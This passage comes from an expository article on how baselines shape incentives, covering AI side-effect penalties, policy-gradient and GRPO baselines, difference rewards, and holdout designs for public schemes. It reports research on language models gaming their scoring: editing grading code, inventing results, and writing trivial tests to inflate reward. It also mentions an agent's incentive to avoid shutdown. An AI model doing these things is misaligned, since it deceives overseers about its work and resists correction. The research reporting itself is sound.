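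Another of Krakovna's examples is a car on a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, doing nothing keeps the car moving at a steady speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default, so the agent gets no penalty for hitting the pedestrian and would probably get one for stopping. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive, which gives the agent a reason to stop at the light.

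This is a serious objection because many ordinary tasks have this structure. Lighting a stove or making a surgical incision, for example, starts something that would do harm if the person stopped there. Once an agent has been penalized for that harm, it has no further reason to prevent it.

### Proposed repairs

Krakovna mainly proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent receives a single reward of 50 for lifting the vase, it keeps that reward even if it puts the vase back. If it instead receives 3 for every step in which the vase is safe, minus a penalty of 1 per step for deviating from the baseline, it gains 2 per step by not putting the vase back. In the door example, the task reward covers only the trip to the store, so the agent still has a reason to close the door.

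If the designer can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction simulation from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has collected its 50, the safe vase becomes part of the baseline. The designer still needs rollouts at each restart, or a harm already under way would become part of the new baseline unnoticed. Rewards must also be rare, because if the agent earned a little for each step towards the store, the baseline would restart so often that it would behave much like the stepwise one.

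Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm. Many tasks, such as running a factory, are never finished. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, which may be a worse problem than a broken vase.

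They suggest using cause and effect to distinguish good offsetting from bad. The agent should leave alone whatever results from achieving its goal, and may undo everything else. The vase being unbroken is a result of lifting it off the belt, while opening the door is only a step towards reaching the store. This gives the right answer in both cases, but someone has to supply a causal graph of the environment, and the proposal doesn't yet cover tasks without a clear goal state.

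Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a limit based on time. The agent plans several steps at once, and the baseline is what would happen if it did nothing from the start of the plan. An agent whose plan covers leaving the house would close the door. It would have no reason to reverse a change it made long ago, and reversing it could be harmful because people may have made decisions that rely on it. But the designer has to choose the length of the plan, and any harm that appears after the plan ends brings no penalty.

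### Future tasks

The paper with the door example also proposes a different definition of a side effect. Breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the world, and a task the agent could finish in N steps adds γᴺ. The designer averages this over many possible tasks and multiplies the average by β.

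On its own, this reward brings back interference. Future tasks that involve the sushi require the sushi to exist, so the agent takes it away from the customer. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the reference agent would need N′ steps to finish the future task, the reward becomes

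γ^max(N, N′)

In the restaurant example, the customer has eaten the reference agent's sushi, so N′ is infinite and the reward is zero whatever the real agent does. Suppose instead that the reference agent would need 10 steps to put flowers in a vase. With γ at 0.99, the real agent earns 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if it could put the flowers in the vase within 10 steps. It earns no more if it could finish in fewer steps, and it earns zero if it has broken the vase.

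The paper also defines the incentive to interfere precisely enough that researchers can prove whether an agent has it. An agent has this incentive if, with the reward for the current task removed, it could earn more by departing from the baseline policy than by following it. Since max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′, no other behaviour can earn more than the baseline policy does. This proves that the incentive is absent in deterministic environments, where the method produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

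Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on one day in ten. The agent should leave the visitor alone on that day and avoid breaking the vase itself on the other nine. A baseline that averages over the ten days doesn't distinguish these cases, so the designer needs to know what would have happened on the day in question. A simulator can rerun that day with the same random events, but nobody can replay a day in a real house.

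Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on the sushi and box environments and on one with a vase on the agent's shortest path. They also used versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the agent collects coins. The table shows the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect elsewhere.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
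|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

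The baseline policy removed nearly all the interference and did not change the side effects, as the theory predicts. With three boxes, the neural network made the method feasible, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward.

The method starts its baseline at the beginning of the episode, which Krakovna and colleagues recommend over the stepwise version because of the door problem. This again gives the agent an incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt, so the designer still needs a task reward that prevents it.

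### When doing nothing means a crash

All of these methods need a definition of doing nothing, and doing nothing can be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. At any moment, if the agent did nothing, the car would run off the road and crash. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can spill coffee on the seats without a penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

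Starting the simulation earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, in which case doing nothing from the start also causes a crash. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave an earlier example of this difficulty in 2016, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. It suggests replacing inaction with a policy that people know to be safe, even if it does the job badly.

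For the car, that policy might be to follow the road. But Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the specific task, and a general penalty was supposed to spare designers that work. Another option is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as its reference value. Kosoy's reference measures performance rather than side effects, but the same idea would give the car a baseline in which a person drives. The designer would then need a good model of that person's driving.

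Researchers also disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent safe behaviour, while Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalised for events it didn't cause. The default seems right in the restaurant, where the agent isn't responsible for the sushi, but wrong in the car, where the agent is driving. Someone has to decide what the agent is responsible for before simulating a baseline. School scoring had the same difficulty, because its models didn't define the alternative school used for comparison.

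Rollouts have a similar weakness because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent can't prepare to land, so the penalty includes a fall it would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

They also warn that a simulated baseline can be too exact. In a chaotic world, almost anything the agent does will eventually change the weather, so the real world will differ from the simulated one in countless ways that don't matter. A high β will then stop the agent from acting, while a β low enough to let it work may no longer deter real harm. One remedy, which Lindner and colleagues credit to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two exact histories. A storm that is equally likely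 either way would then add nothing to the penalty.

### Language-model agents

The choice of baseline is still unsettled in late 2026. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* says that the literature on side effects usually compares the agent's behaviour with taking no action, but recent papers define inaction in different ways. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline because that baseline penalises each effect only once and does not penalise inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action that the designer or a baseline policy supplies. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats an agent's actions as insurable risks, lets the contract specify what counts as doing nothing.

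Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds attainable utility into a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. In the one-round version, the hypothetical do-nothing action leaves the world exactly as it was, so the baseline is the world just before the agent acted. This works if nothing else is changing. On the sushi belt, the agent would be penalized for the belt's movement and would again have a reason to interfere. Nayebi leaves open how to extend the impact measure to agents that use tools for hours at a time.

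*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty modelled on attainable utility to language-model agents and lets the designer choose a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring.

Some researchers studying office assistants have replaced the simulated baseline with a list of permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so forwarding either is a violation.

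The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and 8.4 percent otherwise, and individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested, so these rates may be out of date. Requiring confirmation reduced violations by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. A designer who raises β faces a similar trade-off.

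A list of permissions avoids several of the problems with baselines. The agent isn't blamed for what other people do, so it has no reason to interfere with them. Offsetting doesn't help it, because an unauthorised change still counts even if the agent reverses it. But closing the front door would also count as damage unless the list's author had included it. Somebody has to write a new list for every task, which is close to the work that a general impact penalty was meant to avoid. The test also checks only whether a change was authorised and whether outsiders could see it, not how much harm it did.

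Another approach is to label the tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a widely used protocol that lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, although these labels are advisory under the specification. The paper also describes a system that blocks actions that would be hard to reverse.

Even a correct read-only label can mislead an agent about what it is about to lose. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where reading something removes an option. For example, suppose a company can revise a sealed bid until somebody opens it. An assistant that opens the bid to check the figures changes nothing in the file, but the company can no longer correct a mistake. Relative reachability would penalise this because states with a corrected bid can no longer be reached. A test that counts only unauthorised changes to files and messages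 would miss it.

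## When can an agent move its own baseline?

Rumford's mill could raise its own baseline by turning down a generator for five days. Harbour, with a patient list and a baseline of 55 recoveries set in advance, could not change its baseline at all. To see why this matters, suppose an agent takes action a, gets the result Y(a) and receives the score Y(a) − B. If B is the same whatever the agent does, it cancels when the agent compares two actions a and a′:

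[Y(a) − B] − [Y(a′) − B] = Y(a) − Y(a′)

The action with the highest score is then also the one with the best result. If B depends on the action, the comparison becomes

[Y(a) − Y(a′)] − [B(a) − B(a′)]

and the agent gains from anything that lowers the baseline by more than it lowers the result. When Harbour skipped early care, it lost 20 recoveries but lowered its baseline by 30, so its score rose by 10.

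Under this independence condition, B can be wrong, as Harbour's was, and can vary with the weather, other people's choices or anything the agent knew before it acted. If B is random, only its average has to be the same for every action. But an agent that can refuse to take part will do so if B is too high.

The cancellation also depends on subtracting the baseline. An impact penalty instead measures distance from the baseline, and an agent can reduce that distance by moving the world towards a baseline it can't change. That is why the agent in the sushi restaurant, whose baseline is the fixed starting state, takes the dish off the belt.

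A baseline can depend on the action without changing how the score ranks actions. If B = 10 + Y(a) ÷ 4, the score is ¾Y(a) − 10, which ranks actions exactly as Y(a) does. An agent that weighs its score against its own effort will try less hard, because an extra point of result adds only three-quarters of a point to the score. The distortion is worse when the agent can lower B by a point while losing less than a point of Y.

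### Several periods

An agent scored repeatedly chooses today's action with later scores in mind. At time t it maximises

Σ δᵏ⁻ᵗ(Y_k − B_k), summed over k = t, t + 1, t + 2, …

where δ is the weight on each period relative to the one before. Today's action must now leave every later baseline unchanged as well as today's. A scheme can pass this test within each year and fail it across years, as happens with the ratchet effect.

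The failure is complete when each baseline is the previous result and the agent cares equally about every period. Over three years the total score is

(Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₃ − Y₂) = Y₃ − Y₀

Suppose a clinic had 60 recoveries in the year before scoring began. Its total score over the next three years is 20 whether those years bring 80, 80 and 80 recoveries or 60, 60 and 80. The 40 extra recoveries in the first two years add nothing to its score.

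### Difference rewards

Designers of multi-agent systems, in which many programs work towards a shared goal, can build the independence condition into each program's reward. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer describe one way in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. Each agent receives

G(z) − G(z with this agent's action replaced by a fixed one)

where z is the list of everyone's actions and G is the reward for the system as a whole. The second term is a baseline that does not contain the agent's actual choice. If the agent changes its action and the others don't, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as G does. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that G minus any function of the other agents' actions has this property.

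The benefit appears when agents crowd each other. Suppose that when x people go to a bar, their total enjoyment is x(10 − x), and people who stay at home get nothing.

| People at the bar | Total enjoyment | Equal share | Difference reward for going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | −3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | −7 |

If each person's reward is an equal share of the total, more people will go until attendance reaches nine and the total falls to 9. With difference rewards, a sixth person stays at home, which keeps the total at its maximum of 25.

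Rewarding everyone with the full total would also make the sixth person stay at home, but an agent learning by trial and error would struggle to pick out its own effect among everyone else's. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this with agents that chose one night a week to attend a bar. Agents rewarded with the total and agents given difference rewards both eventually reached the best attendance pattern. Those rewarded with the total took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, five times as long as those given difference rewards, and 6,500 weeks when all nights counted equally, more than 30 times as long.

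The guarantee holds only if the other agents' actions stay the same. If they respond to what one agent did last week, that agent can influence its own baseline this week. The theory therefore requires the designer to hold fixed everything the agent affects. The bar experiment held fixed only the agent's own actions, and the paper takes its good results as a sign that this was close enough.

The baseline can also be the agent's average action, as in the "Aristocrat" utility in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. This can reduce noise further, but the designer has to work out G for each action the agent might have taken.

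### Why a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged

Developers train language models with a related kind of baseline. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a response, receives a reward and becomes more or less likely to give that response again. With the policy-gradient method, the change to the model's parameters is proportional to

[R(y) − b] × ∇log π(y)

Here R(y) is the reward for response y, b is the baseline and π(y) is the probability that the model gives that response. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make y more likely.

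If b does not depend on the response, it has no effect on the average update. The appendix to *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, gives a version of the standard proof. Averaging over responses means weighting each one by its probability, and ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y) ÷ π(y), so

E[b∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) × ∇π(y) ÷ π(y) = b∇Σ π(y) = b∇1 = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1, however the parameters change.

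The baseline does change the noise. Suppose a model gives answer A or B with equal probability, and A earns 101 while B earns 99. In a simple one-parameter model, ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +50.5 | −49.5 | +0.5 |
| Baseline of 100 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Without the baseline, the model swings wildly and makes slow progress towards A. With it, every update is the right one.

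The proof fails if b depends on y, because we can't then move b outside the sum. In the extreme case where b is the response's own reward, every update is zero and the model learns nothing. According to *Le Critique* (2026), the proof still holds if any extra information the baseline uses is independent of the model's next token, given the text so far.

### The group average

A popular way to get b is to have the model answer the same question several times and average the rewards, as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does. This needs no separate model to predict rewards, but each response's own reward is included in the average it is compared with.

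With K responses, the gap between a response's reward and the group average is (K − 1) ÷ K times what it would be against the average of the other responses. Suppose one of four responses earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The group average is 0.25, so the good response scores 0.75, whereas it would score 1 against the other three. Every score in the group shrinks by a quarter, so the direction of the update doesn't change. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) correctly calls the result biased, but a developer can undo the bias by taking slightly larger steps.

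Including an attempt in its own average causes more trouble when groups differ in size. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to improve code for graphics chips over several rounds, and some attempts dropped out along the way. The update shrinks by a sixteenth in a group with 16 surviving attempts and by half in a group of two, so later rounds count for too little. They remove this effect by leaving each attempt out of its own average.

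The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes what the model learns. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the only step that changes the objective. When answers are either right or wrong and the group is large, the division doubles the update on a question the model gets right half the time and multiplies it by about 4.6 on a question the model gets right 5 percent of the time. Training therefore puts relatively more weight on very hard and very easy questions.

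### When responses affect each other's rewards

A response that is left out of the average used as its baseline can still move that baseline if it influences the other responses' rewards. This happens when developers reward variety, which they increasingly do because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers alike. A response that differs from the others earns a bonus, but it also raises the others' bonuses, which raises its own baseline.

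Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequence. To maximise the group's average reward, training should credit each response with

own reward + its effect on the other responses' total reward

GRPO, on average, credits it with

own reward − its effect on the other responses' total reward ÷ (K − 1)

The second term has the wrong sign, so a response gains by lowering the rewards of the other responses. Northtown's job centre had the same incentive when it could raise its score by putting people in Southtown out of work.

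Suppose the model gives two answers of quality 0.8, and each earns 0.8 if they are identical or 2.4 if they are completely different. Either way, both answers earn the same reward, so both score zero against the group average. With two responses, this kind of bonus therefore has no effect under GRPO. With four responses the bonus keeps a third of its proper weight, and with eight it keeps three-sevenths. The share stays below half however large the group is.

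Gao and colleagues tested this by training a nine-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people do. GRPO with two responses per question made the model converge on the majority answer, and the model's squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With their own method, the error was 0.08. That method scores each response by the group's total reward minus a suitably scaled total for the group without that response. This is a difference reward of the kind Wolpert and Tumer studied.

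The training formula in this experiment reinforced whatever responses scored well, and some scored well because they lowered the baseline. The model didn't need to understand its baseline or plan to change it for this to happen.

### Giving up options to reduce a penalty

An agent that plans ahead can affect its baseline by changing what it can do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in 2020 using the attainable utility penalty, which compares what an agent could achieve now with what it could have achieved by doing nothing.

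A robot on a grid earns r the first time it stands on a blue button. It is penalized for changes in its ability to achieve one other goal, pressing a red button worth p. A reward n steps away is worth γⁿ times its full value, so moving from n to m steps from the red button carries a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|. The robot isn't trying to press the red button, but it starts seven steps away from it, and the direct route to the blue button passes within three. A 46-step detour avoids the red button but takes the robot up to 30 steps away from it, which also changes what the robot could achieve.

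Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for 31 turns, with no loss of reward except the penalty. To press the red button, it would have to wait for the block to end and then take three more steps, so the button is worth γ³⁴ at the start. Once the block is in place, walking past the button doesn't change when the robot could press it, so the robot incurs one penalty for the block and none for the walk. The table uses r = 2 and p = 1.

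| Choice | Reward minus penalty | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | −0.27 | 1.01 |
| Long route | rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.42 | −0.78 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block southward moves, then take the direct route | rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) | 0.13 | 0.80 |

At γ = 0.8, the robot does best by blocking moves that it would never have made. It then walks the same path past the red button, so its behaviour is no safer. The block only changes what the robot could have done, which is what the penalty measures.

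The result depends on γ. When γ is above about 0.91, or about 0.90 if the block is permanent, the direct route is better than the block. A distant red button then keeps most of its value, so giving it up for 31 turns loses more than walking past it does.

Armstrong presented this as a case of time inconsistency, in which an agent accepts a loss to restrict its later self, and found that the starting-state and inaction baselines allow it too. His follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the way the penalty is calculated. The scorer works out what the robot could achieve by looking for the best plan among the robot's available moves, and the robot can change which moves are available. The robot would have no such reason to restrict itself if the penalty depended only on the state of the world.

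Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the inconsistency arises because the example treats the block as something outside the environment. If the model of the environment includes the block, it needs a variable that records whether the robot's moves are restricted. The agent is then formally consistent, because it is maximising an ordinary reward. But that reward depends on whether the robot has restricted itself, which is what the designer didn't want. Armstrong also accepted in his follow-up that redescribing the block this way doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

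A reader of the follow-up pointed out that the trick works only if the scorer accounts for the restriction. An outside scorer could still calculate the penalty as if the robot were free to move south. Delegation raises a similar problem, because an agent may be able to hand a task to another agent while its own measured abilities stay the same.

### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed reading such incentives from a diagram, so that designers can spot them before building the agent. The designer draws the agent's decision, its score and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects.

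*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two properties of a variable. A variable has value of control if being able to set it would raise the agent's score. It has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision can also affect the score through it. This incentive requires a path of arrows in the diagram from the decision through the variable to the score.

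Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It would also benefit if the user had started out with different opinions, but it cannot change the starting opinions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) had already criticised the 2019 definition for failing to make this distinction and so overstating agents' incentives.

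A baseline that counts towards the score nearly always has value of control, meaning that the agent would benefit from being able to set it. Whether the agent has an incentive to control the baseline depends on which arrows lead into it in the causal diagram.

| Baseline | Path from the agent's action to its score |
|---|---|
| A figure set before the agent acts | None through the baseline |
| Last year's output | This year's output → next year's baseline → next year's score |
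| A neighbouring town | Hiring in Northtown → jobs in Southtown → Northtown's score |
| A group average, with a bonus for variety | One response → the other responses' rewards → the average → its score |
| What Armstrong's robot could achieve by doing nothing | Blocking its own moves → the best plan available → the penalty |

The incentive requires a path, but a path only means that some choice of numbers would create the incentive, and the actual numbers may not. For example, the ordinary group average has a path from each response through its reward to its baseline, but this only shrinks the update. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that the designer has to get the arrows right. A designer who forgot that the two towns share a labour market would leave out the arrow to Southtown and wrongly conclude that the baseline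 was safe.

An agent can also change a variable without having an incentive to control it. Suppose a factory's pollution damages the records an auditor will use to calculate another factory's baseline. The first factory gains nothing from the damage, but the records are still wrong. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same diagrams to "delicate" parts of the environment, which designers particularly want to avoid giving the agent an incentive to control.

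### Incentive without opportunity

Even if the diagram contains a path, an agent has to find a way to use it. For instance, an agent rewarded for speeding up a program could raise its score by making the original version run more slowly, but only if it has access to the original or to the timing code.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how much access to scoring files affects language models' use of exploits. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as cleaning data and speeding up code. The ordinary set-up, like many public tests, left scoring scripts and related files within the models' reach. The models used an exploit in 6.5 percent of cases, including reading stored answers, inventing results for skipped steps and editing the code that measured their performance.

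Thaman then moved the grader outside the models' workspace, protected its files, removed the stored answers and checked intermediate steps. The exploit rate fell to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The models were the same, so exploits fell because they had fewer opportunities. Protecting the grader and its files helped more than any other single change, and on its own cut the exploit rate to 3.8 percent.

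All 13 models cheated more often when the honest work was made harder, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Newer models have since replaced these, and the figures cover all kinds of exploit, not just baseline manipulation. But they suggest that a model that leaves an accessible baseline alone on easy tasks may change it on hard ones.

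### Models that produce their own reference data

The experiments closest to baseline manipulation involve models that help create the standard they are later scored against. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a Google DeepMind model coding problems in two steps. The model first wrote tests for the program and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, even if they covered only a small part of the problem. It then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing those tests.

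With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, many with the same answer. Almost any program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests it had not written.

The researchers also trained the model so that each step was reinforced only by its own reward, which meant the test-writing step gained nothing from making the next step easier. This version had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. It also tried easy tests during training, so it had the same opportunity to adopt them, but nothing rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control all its later rewards, while the short-sighted one has an incentive to control only the current one.

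The experiment was deliberately simple, and the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at first so that it had room to improve. Short-sighted training also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. An agent trained this way may miss good long-term plans, unless a supervisor can see their value in advance and reward the early steps.

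A model can also supply the answers used to score it. When developers lack correct answers to a set of problems, they sometimes have the model answer each one several times and reward the responses that match the most common answer. This reference is a target to match rather than a number to subtract, but the score again depends on something that training can change.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed a small model trained in this way on mathematics problems. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end it answered "1" to nearly every problem, and its accuracy matched the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. When the researchers let training directly adjust only the reasoning before the final answer, and not the answer itself, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on correct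 answers. This is good evidence that the collapse came from the model's influence on its own answer key.

Models that are more accurate at the start do better. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 76.3 to 79.8 percent under majority voting before slipping to 75.1. At the other extreme, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on competition problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong from the start. The model's answers came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

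Majority voting sometimes works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers an explanation. Across five models, updates based on majority votes pointed in almost the same direction as updates based on correct answers, even though many of the votes were wrong. Unrelated mistakes on different problems push the model in different directions and largely cancel out in a big enough batch. Flipping up to 30 percent of the correct labels at random did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share according to a common rule destroyed it.

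The two results fit together because a model can make the mistake of answering "The answer is 1" on every problem. The errors then reinforce each other instead of cancelling, and each round of training makes the next round's answer key worse. A developer who has correct answers for even a small sample of problems could watch for this by checking whether the wrong votes increasingly give the same answer.

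## Designs that keep the baseline out of the agent's reach

An agent can't improve its score by manipulating a baseline that its actions don't affect. Difference rewards give software agents such a baseline by recalculating the result with the agent's action replaced, but nobody can rerun a year to see how patients would have fared without a particular hospital. Designers of public schemes instead limit the agent's control over whom to compare, whom to count, and when and how to measure.

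### Random assignment and holdout groups

A holdout group consists of people who qualify for a service but whom a lottery leaves out. Their average result is the baseline. Suppose 200 severely ill patients qualify for treatment at Harbour, and the health authority picks 100 of them by lot. Nothing about a patient, and nothing Harbour wants, affects the draw, so both groups have the same expected recovery rate without treatment:

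E[Y(0) | treated] = E[Y(0) | holdout]

Nobody can observe the counterfactual on the left side, but the authority can measure the right side by counting recoveries in the holdout. If 60 treated patients and 40 holdout patients recover, Harbour scores 20.

Harbour gains nothing by attracting patients who would recover anyway, because the lottery puts about as many of them in the holdout. It also gains nothing by starting just before conditions improve for everyone, or by recording extra risk factors, since no formula uses them.

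The lottery doesn't prevent manipulation before the draw. Harbour could still double its score by skipping early care in the spring, because that lowers recoveries in the holdout more than among treated patients. After the draw, Harbour could also raise its score by harming the holdout, as Northtown could by harming Southtown.

A holdout also leaves some people without treatment that could help them. In this example, 20 more people would have recovered if Harbour had treated all 200. A smaller holdout leaves fewer people untreated but makes the baseline noisier.

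| Holdout | Treated | Recoveries lost | Standard error of the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 175 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 190 | 2 | 15.9 |

With a holdout of ten, chance alone could easily hide a true effect of 20 points.

Withholding a treatment that doctors know saves lives is wrong if there is enough for everyone. A lottery is easier to defend when places are scarce or nobody knows whether the service works. An authority can also use a lottery to decide who gets the service first, but the baseline disappears once the last group starts. For a national law or a single paper mill, there may be no untreated group to compare against.

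### Counting everyone who enrolled

A lottery makes two groups alike only at the start. Suppose 100 people enrol in a job course that has no effect. Half have a 60 percent chance of finding work and half a 20 percent chance, so we would expect 40 to find work. Staff then persuade 30 of the people with a 20 percent chance to leave.

| | People | Found work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the course | 70 | 34 | 49% |
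| Left early | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Everyone who enrolled | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Holdout | 100 | 40 | 40% |

An evaluator who counts only the people who finished a useless course will credit it with a gain of 9 percentage points. With a fixed cohort, the evaluator lists the participants before the scored period and counts all of them at the end, including those who left, so the gain is zero. In an experiment, the same rule is called intention-to-treat. The evaluator compares everyone the lottery assigned to the service with everyone it did not assign, whether or not they took part.

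This rule understates what a good course does for those who finish. If the course raises the chance of work by 10 points for the 70 people who finish and does nothing for the 30 who leave, the measured effect is 7 points. That is a fair score for the job centre, because keeping people on the course is part of its work. Dividing 7 by 0.7 gives the effect on those who finished, but paying the centre on that figure would give it a reason to push out people who gain less than average.

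The evaluator also needs a rule for people whose results are missing. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) describes a strict one from a trial of teacher bonuses in Rwanda. In the first year, the researchers chose which pupils to test from registers that head teachers had compiled at the start of the year. Any chosen pupil who missed the test got the lowest possible score, so a school gained nothing by telling a weak pupil to stay at home. In the second year, the researchers used a list collected in the second trimester, which would not have caught the removal of pupils before then.

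Ohio did the opposite when it excluded pupils who missed 45 or more days. The Rwandan rule is harder to exploit but less fair to individual teachers, who lose points when a pupil falls ill or moves away.

A fixed cohort doesn't stop the job centre from selecting people before the evaluator makes the list. If the centre enrols 70 people with good prospects and 30 with poor ones, 48 will find work, and the useless course will score 8 points against a general baseline of 40 percent. Holding the lottery after enrolment fixes this, because the holdout then has the same mix of people. 48 percent of them find work too, and the score returns to zero.

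### People who are there because of the agent

Suppose Northtown's coaching scheme attracts 50 jobseekers from other towns. They are not on the January list, so the job centre gets neither credit nor blame for whether they find work. The evaluator could add them, but their baseline is what would have happened to them at home, and Northtown has no record of that.

A fertility clinic raises a harder problem, because a child who would never have been conceived without the clinic has no untreated result, even in principle. If the scorer leaves such children out, the clinic can neglect their health without lowering its score. If the scorer gives them a baseline of zero, the clinic gets credit for all of their health and can raise its score just by increasing births. If the baseline is the average child's health, a slightly sickly child counts as a harm, even though that child would otherwise not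 exist.

To determine which of these is right, the scorer has to decide how much it matters that a person exists at all. That is an ethical question, so a lottery or a larger sample can't settle it.

### Frozen and reset baselines

A designer can also fix the baseline figure itself. Like a target set in advance, a fixed baseline removes the ratchet effect, but the longer it stays fixed, the less accurately it may estimate what would have happened without the agent.

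Suppose a medical group's benchmark starts at $10,000 per patient and rises by a preset 4 percent a year. The table shows how the yearly score of a group that does nothing to save money depends on how fast its costs grow.

| Year | Benchmark | Score if costs grow 3% a year | Score if costs grow 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,400 | +$100 | −$100 |
| 5 | $12,167 | +$574 | −$596 |
| 10 | $14,802 | +$1,363 | −$1,487 |

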